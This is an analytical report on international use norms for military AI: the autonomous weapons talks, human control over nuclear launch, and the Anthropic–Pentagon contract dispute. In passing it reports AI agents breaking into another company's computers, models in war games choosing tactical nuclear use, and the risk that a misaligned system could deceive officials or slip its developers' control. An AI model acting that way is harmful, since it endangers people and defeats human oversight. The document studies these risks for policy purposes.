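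To win support for the treaty's narrow ban from American military chiefs and doubtful senators, President John F. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a broader ban would have stopped. A government could similarly agree to limit military uses of AI in return for a promise to leave developers alone.

The partial ban did not prevent later progress. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit the size of underground tests, and from 1976 an international group of scientists in Geneva worked out how to detect hidden explosions with a shared network of seismic stations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 built on their work. Although it has never entered into force, the United States has not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, most countries have stopped testing. The 33 years between the partial and comprehensive bans do not prove that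 the first delayed the second, because the dispute over inspections might have blocked a complete ban in 1963 whatever the public demanded.

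## Autonomous weapons: the United Nations talks, 2013 to 2026

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for longer than almost any other limits on the use of AI. A ban on these weapons is harder to define than a ban on warheads or poison gas, because it would partly cover how a weapon is operated, which an army may be able to change with software alone. Thirteen years of talks have produced no binding rule. In November 2026, states agreed to work on a text for two more years but did not decide whether it would be binding.

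An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that such a weapon attacks when its sensors find something that matches a stored target description. The person who launched it may therefore not know what it will hit, when, or where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

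### How the talks began and what the Red Cross proposes

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights investigator, raised the issue of autonomous weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the report led to talks, which began in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 1995 the members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Since then they have added only one protocol, a 2003 agreement on clearing unexploded munitions.

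The talks moved slowly. In 2018 states extended them with no clear objective, according to *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty by 2026. The next month 164 states backed the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, as the campaign recorded in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). CCW members were more cautious, and asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

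In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly. States would restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Within those limits, a ship could presumably still defend itself automatically against incoming missiles.

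This proposal would cover the development of weapons as well as their use. But as a rule about AI, it is still a use norm, because it forbids building AI into certain weapons and leaves states free to develop the same AI for anything else.

The experts' draft came fairly close to the proposal in some respects. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised its provisions for making autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but wanted its bans extended to weapons that target people. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions at the final session in September. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the two countries' delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified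 targets before a strike. The group then adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. It had to decide what to do with the experts' report, and governments arrived with several plans.

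| Proposed by | Plan | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Agree a treaty within one year | Yes |
| The conference chair, Julien Thöni of Switzerland | Negotiate a protocol within two years | Yes |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Left open |
| United States | Hold talks for five years | No |

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Other counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. No state has a veto there, and resolutions are not binding.

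Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. Their main argument, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, is that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The Red Cross replies that the law does not adequately address the particular risks of weapons whose users cannot foresee what they will strike.

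Reports disagree about where some of the other powers stood. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, summarising The Guardian, lists France, Germany and Britain among those opposed to a binding law. The reports may differ because the plan in the table left the question open. RBC-Ukraine also names China, Iran and Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to. The split was therefore not simply between armed powers and everyone else, although China risked little by showing willingness when others were likely to block a treaty.

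According to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Russia refused at the start of the conference to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end, a demand that no other state backed. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how delegates then weakened the mandate word by word. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but it is unusually detailed.

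At first, a clear majority supported the plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term that Løvold says hardly anyone understood. That became a "protocol", and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

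The final mandate gives states two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

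Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. Nakamitsu stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the news agency AP that they were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". A diplomat from a country that wants a treaty told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

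The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, since the experts must now draft an instrument instead of listing what one might contain. But the states that prevented a binding mandate in 2026 can also prevent a binding text in 2028. By then they will have had two more years to build the weapons, and weapons are rarely easier to give up once armies rely on them.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

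Some of the most detailed evidence that armies already use autonomous weapons comes from a drone attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station there and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, which summarises a New York Times investigation published in August, operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software then chose the exact target, probably some propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building.

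Ukrainian specialists noticed that the drone had no antennas for remote control. This proved little by itself, because a drone can also follow a programmed route without a pilot. They learned more from a small Nvidia computer whose contents the Russians had not encrypted. It held code and pictures of terrain which, in their view, showed that the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

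It is unclear whether this computer came from the drone that killed the three people. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that the drone survived in unexpectedly good condition, while Rzeczpospolita mentions two unexploded drones from earlier attacks. Most of the people who examined the evidence also work for one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she also cautioned that the technology does not make every stage of an operation autonomous.

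Reports from November still disagreed about whether armies use such weapons. International Business Times UK cited experts who saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use, and WGCU described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as remotely controlled by people. The Red Cross says autonomous weapons are already a reality. The dispute is probably partly about definitions. With many earlier drones, an operator chose a target and AI steered the drone over the last stretch. In Zaporizhzhia, people apparently chose a petrol station and software chose what to hit there. A treaty would have to specify how precisely a person must choose the target.

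### What full compliance would prevent

If every state adopted the whole Red Cross proposal and the human check that the experts removed in September, and everyone obeyed, no machine would hunt people on its own in war. An army could not release a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone carrying a poster, one of the possibilities WGCU's report describes.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a less simple case. It seems to have been looking for tanks of gas, so a ban on targeting people would not directly apply, but a ban on unpredictable weapons might. Limits on targets and places would probably have kept the drone out of a city. However, the general law of war already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian property, and full obedience to that law might also have prevented the strike.

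Such a treaty would also make one form of loss of control less dangerous, by removing some of the deadliest opportunities for a system to act on its own. An army could not let a system use lethal force if its behaviour was unpredictable, whether because of a misaligned goal or an ordinary fault. Limits on area and duration would help even if tests missed the problem, because a weapon that works for an hour over one stretch of sea can do less harm than an unrestricted one. The predictability requirement would also push weapons makers to test their systems, so it would work partly like a rule for AI developers, but only for weapons.

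ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the Red Cross as saying that AI systems are showing the potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The Red Cross sees this as a reason to make rules for weapons quickly. That makes sense if the concern is what such a system could do with a weapon, but a weapons treaty would not make the system itself easier to control.

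The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Under this definition, the treaty would also not cover the internal deployment of a general-purpose model, or the training of one even if it later becomes part of a weapon.

AI agents that carry out cyber operations would probably fall outside the treaty too. An agent might choose which computer networks to attack and break into them without human approval, much as an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets. But the CCW deals with conventional weapons, and negotiators would need to extend the usual meaning of that term to cover an agent that works only through software.

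Leaving out systems that advise soldiers is harder to defend, because their errors can kill people. The Israeli army has used two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to help identify targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) notes that these are algorithmic support and should not be confused with weapons that decide and attack by themselves. The human check that the experts removed would have applied to targets like these, although automation bias could weaken it.

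The treaty's ban on hunting people would protect less against concentration of power than it appears to, because the CCW applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not to riots and similar disturbances. A new CCW protocol therefore might not cover a ruler who sent autonomous drones against demonstrators, although human rights law would still apply. Human Rights Watch asked for the text to refer to that law. A separate treaty could cover policing as well as war, which would matter more for preventing unchecked power than many of the details that delegates argued over in Geneva.

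### Why nobody can easily check compliance

A drone might carry a camera, a small computer, a radio and an explosive charge. The computer checks the camera's images for objects it has been trained to recognise. When it finds a match, it sends the image to an operator and waits for approval. A software change could make the drone attack without waiting. The drone would look the same, and its owners could change the setting back before an inspector arrived.

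The inspector could ask to read the software. A country would be reluctant to allow this, because a rival might learn from the code which objects the drone recognises and how to hide from it. The inspector would also learn only what that copy of the software could do on that day. To find out whether a person approved a particular strike, the inspector would need reliable records from the drone or its operators, and armies do not normally share such records with their enemies.

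The Ukrainian investigation shows how much a check after the event may depend on luck. The specialists had wreckage and a computer that the Russians had left unencrypted. An army that expected its drones to be captured could easily encrypt their computers. Poison gas often leaves recognisable injuries, but an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two variables explain why states can agree to limit some technologies but not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military versions or uses of a technology from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and civilian economy.

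If military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look closely to catch a violation. If the technology is also highly integrated, meaning it is everywhere, a close look exposes many things unrelated to the agreement, such as other weapons or commercial secrets. States can cope with one of these problems more easily than with both. When both are present, an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating reveals more than states are willing to show.

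AI does badly on both variables, though its parts differ.

| Part | How distinguishable is it? | How integrated is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small computer, like the one in the Russian drones | Hardly at all, since armies and civilians buy the same product | Highly; students, programmers and start-ups buy it |
| Software trained to recognise targets | Only after close examination | The method is common in industry, though the list of targets may not be |
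| Armed drone | Usually easy to identify as a weapon | Common in modern armies |
| General-purpose model | Hardly at all, since one copy can do military and civilian work | Very highly |

Armed drones may be harder to control than they seem, because a treaty on autonomous weapons needs to separate military drones that wait for a person's approval before attacking from those that do not. An inspector can seldom tell these apart from outside. Vaynman and Volpe's first variable only concerns the distinction between military and civilian technology, which an inspector can often make from outside.

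Controls on components would not help much either. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but Russian buyers can get it from intermediaries for a few hundred dollars. A software company can refuse to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did, but drone makers do not need a leading model to recognise a propane tank.

Some checks would still be possible. A treaty could require armies to keep records of who approved each attack, and investigators could ask for them after a suspicious strike. Defectors and captured weapons would reveal some violations. States have also accepted a ban on blinding lasers with little verification, though these weapons were never likely to decide a war.

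Autonomy is more useful to an army. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals, and a drone that can choose its own target does not need its pilot after it loses the signal. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, probably because Ukrainian jamming disrupts satellite navigation. A country that obeyed the treaty while its enemy cheated could lose many of its drones to jamming and have little proof that the enemy had cheated.

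### Are use norms the achievable option?

The argument from feasibility depends on rivals giving up little when they accept a limit on use. Here they would give up a use that accounts for much of the weapons' value, so it is not surprising that Russia and the United States resisted. Their resistance is evidence against the claim that rivals will generally accept a limit if it concerns use alone.

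Defenders of that claim can blame the CCW's requirement for consensus, since most members wanted binding rules and would probably have got them under majority voting. Countries frustrated with the CCW have agreed treaties outside it before, on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The leading supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, perhaps through the General Assembly.

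That would make a treaty easier to reach but would not bring in the states whose restraint matters most to their rivals. The landmine treaty had some effect beyond its members, since stigma can influence a country that has not signed. WGCU reports that the United States never joined, yet over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks. But ThePrint notes that several European members have recently withdrawn because of threats from Russia, which has not signed the treaty.

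A weaker form of the claim may still hold. The United States and Russia accepted the experts' report in September, and the United States was willing to discuss non-binding guidelines. Rivals may therefore be able to agree on norms for use when the norms are voluntary or when the forbidden use has little military value. A binding rule against a use that armies want, and that nobody can easily check, faces many of the same obstacles as a limit on capability. In some respects it may be harder to check, because a very large training run needs a data centre that outsiders might find, while a setting in a drone leaves no comparable trace.

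The talks show that a rule's being a use norm is a poor predictor of whether rivals will accept it. Better predictors are how much they value the forbidden activity and whether they can catch each other doing it. None of this shows that states would accept a capability limit more readily than a use norm. The governments that rejected a rule on one class of weapon might well reject a rule on all advanced AI more forcefully.

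The weapons talks have also not yet led to anything broader. They gave diplomats a provisional definition and long practice in discussing human control, which later negotiators might reuse. But SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to connect the talks with wider discussions of military AI. According to Dwan, the UN's other work on AI grew largely out of separate concerns about human rights, ethics and development, and did not depend on an agreement about weapons.

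## Keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands

No limit on the use of AI has wider support among the great powers than the rule that a human must decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon. The five countries recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have all endorsed some version of it, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. They did this within about four years, while thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons produced no binding rule. But the nuclear rule isn't in any treaty either, and governments have mostly not specified what AI may do before the human decides.

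### What the governments promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...", which they described as long-standing policy. A working paper has no legal force, and the other members of the treaty did not have to adopt it.

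Governments repeated the promise almost word for word in a statement at a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, adding that human control was "especially crucial". The statement is also voluntary. Sixty countries signed it, including the three Western nuclear powers but not Russia or China, according to *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a brief from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

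China joined the United States in a shorter statement that November, in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They did not mention the actions that inform or execute the decision.

In the defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, the US Congress made it policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, for both informing and executing the president's decisions. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military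 adopts AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

Russia has made its promises unilaterally. It told the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But in 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and were not actively discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

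Support became much weaker when other countries tried to turn the principle into a common standard. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which concerns AI in nuclear command systems. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted no. The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which its delegation feared could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

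In November 2026 the three largest nuclear powers had an opportunity to put the norm in a joint agreement. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China, Russia and the United States were trying to reach an agreement on AI in the nuclear sphere before their leaders met in Shenzhen. The leaders' statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI.

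The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Donald Trump and Xi had separately agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

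### A launch decision, step by step

Suppose American satellites report missiles flying towards the United States. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Once officers check the warning, the president may have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire back before the missiles land. The process has roughly six steps.

1. **Sensors.** Satellites detect the heat of the launches, and radars on the ground pick up the missiles some minutes later. AI can help to separate real signals from noise.
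2. **Warning assessment.** Officers compare the reports with what they know about the crisis and judge whether the attack is real. AI can combine data from many sources into one picture. A general-purpose model could also write the summary that officers read, and it might leave out a detail that would have made them doubt the warning.
3. **Options.** The president chooses from attack plans that the military has prepared. A model could rank the plans, estimate how many people each would kill, or draft a new one.
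4. **Advice.** Senior officials and commanders speak to the president. They may have used a model to predict what the enemy's leader will do next, and the president may not know which parts of their advice came from it.
5. **Order.** The president decides and uses secret codes to prove who is giving the order.
6. **Transmission.** A command centre sends a short coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. The crews check the message and carry out the order. A model has no obvious job here, though an attack on the network could block or corrupt the message.

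The commitments cover different parts of this process.

| Step | 2022 paper and Seoul text | Biden–Xi statement | US law for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes, where "critical to informing" the decision | No | No |
| Warning assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Options | Yes | No | No |
| Advice | Yes | No | No |
| Order | Yes | Yes | Takes for granted that the president decides |
| Transmission | Yes, as part of "executing" the decision | Unclear | Yes |

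The 2022 wording covers the whole process, but it requires only human "control and involvement". An officer who reads a model's summary aloud to the president is involved, but the text does not require the officer to see the original data, have time to question the summary, or know how often the model is wrong.

The false alarm of 1983 shows how AI could help or hinder human judgement. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet warning partly because the satellite reported so few missiles. A system that reduced the same data to "attack confirmed, high confidence" would have hidden that clue. A better system might have flagged the unusually low number before he noticed it, or identified sunlight on the clouds as the cause of the alarm. The Future of Life Institute argues that faster AI analysis can likewise give people longer to think, but if both sides use the speed to act faster, neither gains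 time and both may have to leave more to the machines.

### When people trust the machine

Automation bias is a particular danger in warning assessment and advice. People who rely on an automated system may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid makes mistakes. They asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Half also had a computer that warned them about problems and recommended responses. The computer was usually right, and the researchers told the students that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared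 with about 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

The students were not trained officers, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. Officers who run warning systems practise for false alarms and have strong reasons to be careful. But the students could check the computer by glancing at a gauge, while a president can't easily check a claim about what an enemy leader intends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

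The Future of Life Institute proposes two fairly simple remedies: checking any AI used for threat detection against another source of information, and keeping an *air gap*, meaning no electronic connection, between the launch command and the systems that provide warnings and advice. An air gap would stop a faulty warning system from firing a missile by itself, but a person could still believe the system and fire one. The second source of information therefore probably matters more for automation bias. It must be independent, though, because two models trained on much the same data could make the same mistake.

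### Language models in simulated crises

How language models behave in a nuclear crisis matters if leaders are going to hear advice from them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of an invented nuclear power against another model. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline, and random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

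The models played 21 games over 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Large-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was usually cautious in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reported the 95 percent figure as covering "nuclear blackmail or escalation", a broader category than the tactical nuclear use Payne counted.

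The deadline result is the most worrying one for real launch decisions, because leaders would make them under severe time pressure. Even so, the study is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. It included only 21 games, all three models are now well behind the leading ones, and a different scenario or list of actions might have produced different results. It had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show that the models were more warlike than people would have been in the same game. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, since their training data included many stories and strategy books in which crises escalate.

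The results are also hard to apply to the norm because Payne's models made the decisions themselves, which the norm forbids. A model that only advises might behave differently, and its user might ignore its advice. To study the effect of advice, researchers would need to give human officers the same crisis with and without a model's recommendations and compare their decisions.

### Why agreement came easily

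National leaders give up very little by accepting the norm, and it protects their own authority, which they value. When a president promises that a human will decide on nuclear war, he usually means himself. Harry Truman kept that authority away from his own generals, and his successors have had no more reason to give it to a computer.

Each country also has reasons to keep the promise whatever its rivals do. A state that let software launch its missiles would risk starting a war by mistake, in which retaliation would destroy its own cities. A nuclear power therefore seldom loses anything by keeping launch decisions in human hands, which makes the norm more like the electronic locks that the United States was happy to see on Soviet weapons than like a limit on autonomous drones.

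A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want retaliation to happen without them. The Soviet Union had this fear in the 1980s and built a system called Perimeter. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but that the finished system left the final step to a few duty officers in a bunker. So even a government with a strong motive to automate retaliation kept people in the process, well before anyone proposed a norm about AI. This suggests that the present norm mostly confirms what nuclear powers already wanted. It may still be useful if faster missiles or better surveillance make automatic retaliation more tempting.

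The governments could all agree on "human control" partly because the term is vague enough that none of them had to reveal or remove the AI in its warning systems. Their votes on resolution 80/23 suggest they are much less willing to accept outside supervision of these systems.

A stricter version would be hard to check. Inspectors would need to see how a rival's nuclear command works, which is one of any country's most closely guarded secrets. Physical safeguards such as an air gap would be easier to inspect than software, but even showing inspectors where the gap is might help an attacker. States have managed without such checks because they expect one another to keep the promise out of self-interest. If an AI system gave its owner an advantage, they would have less reason to trust an unverified promise about it.

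### What full compliance would prevent

If every nuclear power obeyed the narrow Biden–Xi wording, no machine would decide on its own to start or join a nuclear war. That is valuable, since nuclear war would be close to the worst harm imaginable. A misaligned system would have to deceive or persuade a person before it could cause one.

The norm of human control over launch decisions would not stop an AI system from causing a crisis from outside the launch process. American and Chinese experts described one such danger in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). An AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving the government that owned the network only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it. This could happen while both presidents kept full control of their weapons, and the AI system might belong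 to a company that never intended the interference. Preventing the interference would require better control of the AI system or better protection of the network.

How such a rule affects concentration of power depends on its wording. If it requires only that a human make the decision, a ruler could comply while using machines to replace every officer and crew member who carries out a launch. The 2022 paper and the US law also require people to take part in executing the order, so someone could still refuse. But neither text limits the authority of the leader who gives the order.

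### Has it opened the way to wider talks?

Defenders of use limits can point to a promising series of steps by the United States and China. The two countries agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. In September 2026 they announced a wider dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Two months later, on Bessent's account, their presidents extended the principle of human involvement to all major military operations. Lonergan connects the September dialogue with the 2024 statement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

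The 2024 statement may have helped bring about the new dialogue, but the order of events alone does not prove it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, which gave both governments a new reason to talk about accidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions this break-in when explaining what the channel might be for. The dialogue also began under a different American president from the one who made the 2024 statement.

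The dialogue also hasn't clearly taken up launch decisions. The plans that experts described to VOA concern notifying the other side when an AI system causes serious harm or breaks into computers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, said that both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command. Such notice would help after something had gone wrong, but it would not set rules for who may launch a weapon or what information AI may provide to them beforehand.

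Bessent gave critics their best evidence that the norm requires little sacrifice because it does not limit the race for general AI capability. When a CNBC interviewer asked how the United States could agree on limits with China while also trying to win that race, he said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said in the interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

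The critics are therefore right about the norm's reach so far. It may have spread from nuclear weapons to other military decisions between 2024 and 2026, but it still covers only uses of AI and does not restrict building AI or bind the companies that build it. The defenders can reasonably answer that two years is a short time, and that leaders who have discussed one danger may find it easier to discuss another. But the ease of this first agreement is a poor guide to the next, because a limit on capability would require both leaders to give up something they want.

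## Anthropic and the Pentagon: surveillance, weapons and concentrated power

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let the US military use Claude under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. When the company refused, the government moved to shut it out of federal work.

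The dispute is a useful test of the critics' worry about concentration of power, because a small group trying to take over a country would probably want both forbidden uses. It also shows that a norm is hard to enforce against a state that breaks it at home, since the state normally enforces it.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The military used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than Anthropic's ordinary customers get. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development. The two prohibitions applied throughout. The Pentagon did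 not treat them as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new military platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

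Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet operate lethal autonomous weapons reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection about reliability but would strengthen the one about surveillance.

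Distrust grew further after an Anthropic executive questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, later cited the question as evidence that Anthropic might interfere with military work. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

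On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security requires it.

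Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

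Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with different wording, and that the company had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
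| What the government may restrict | Supplies for the military's national security systems | An agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
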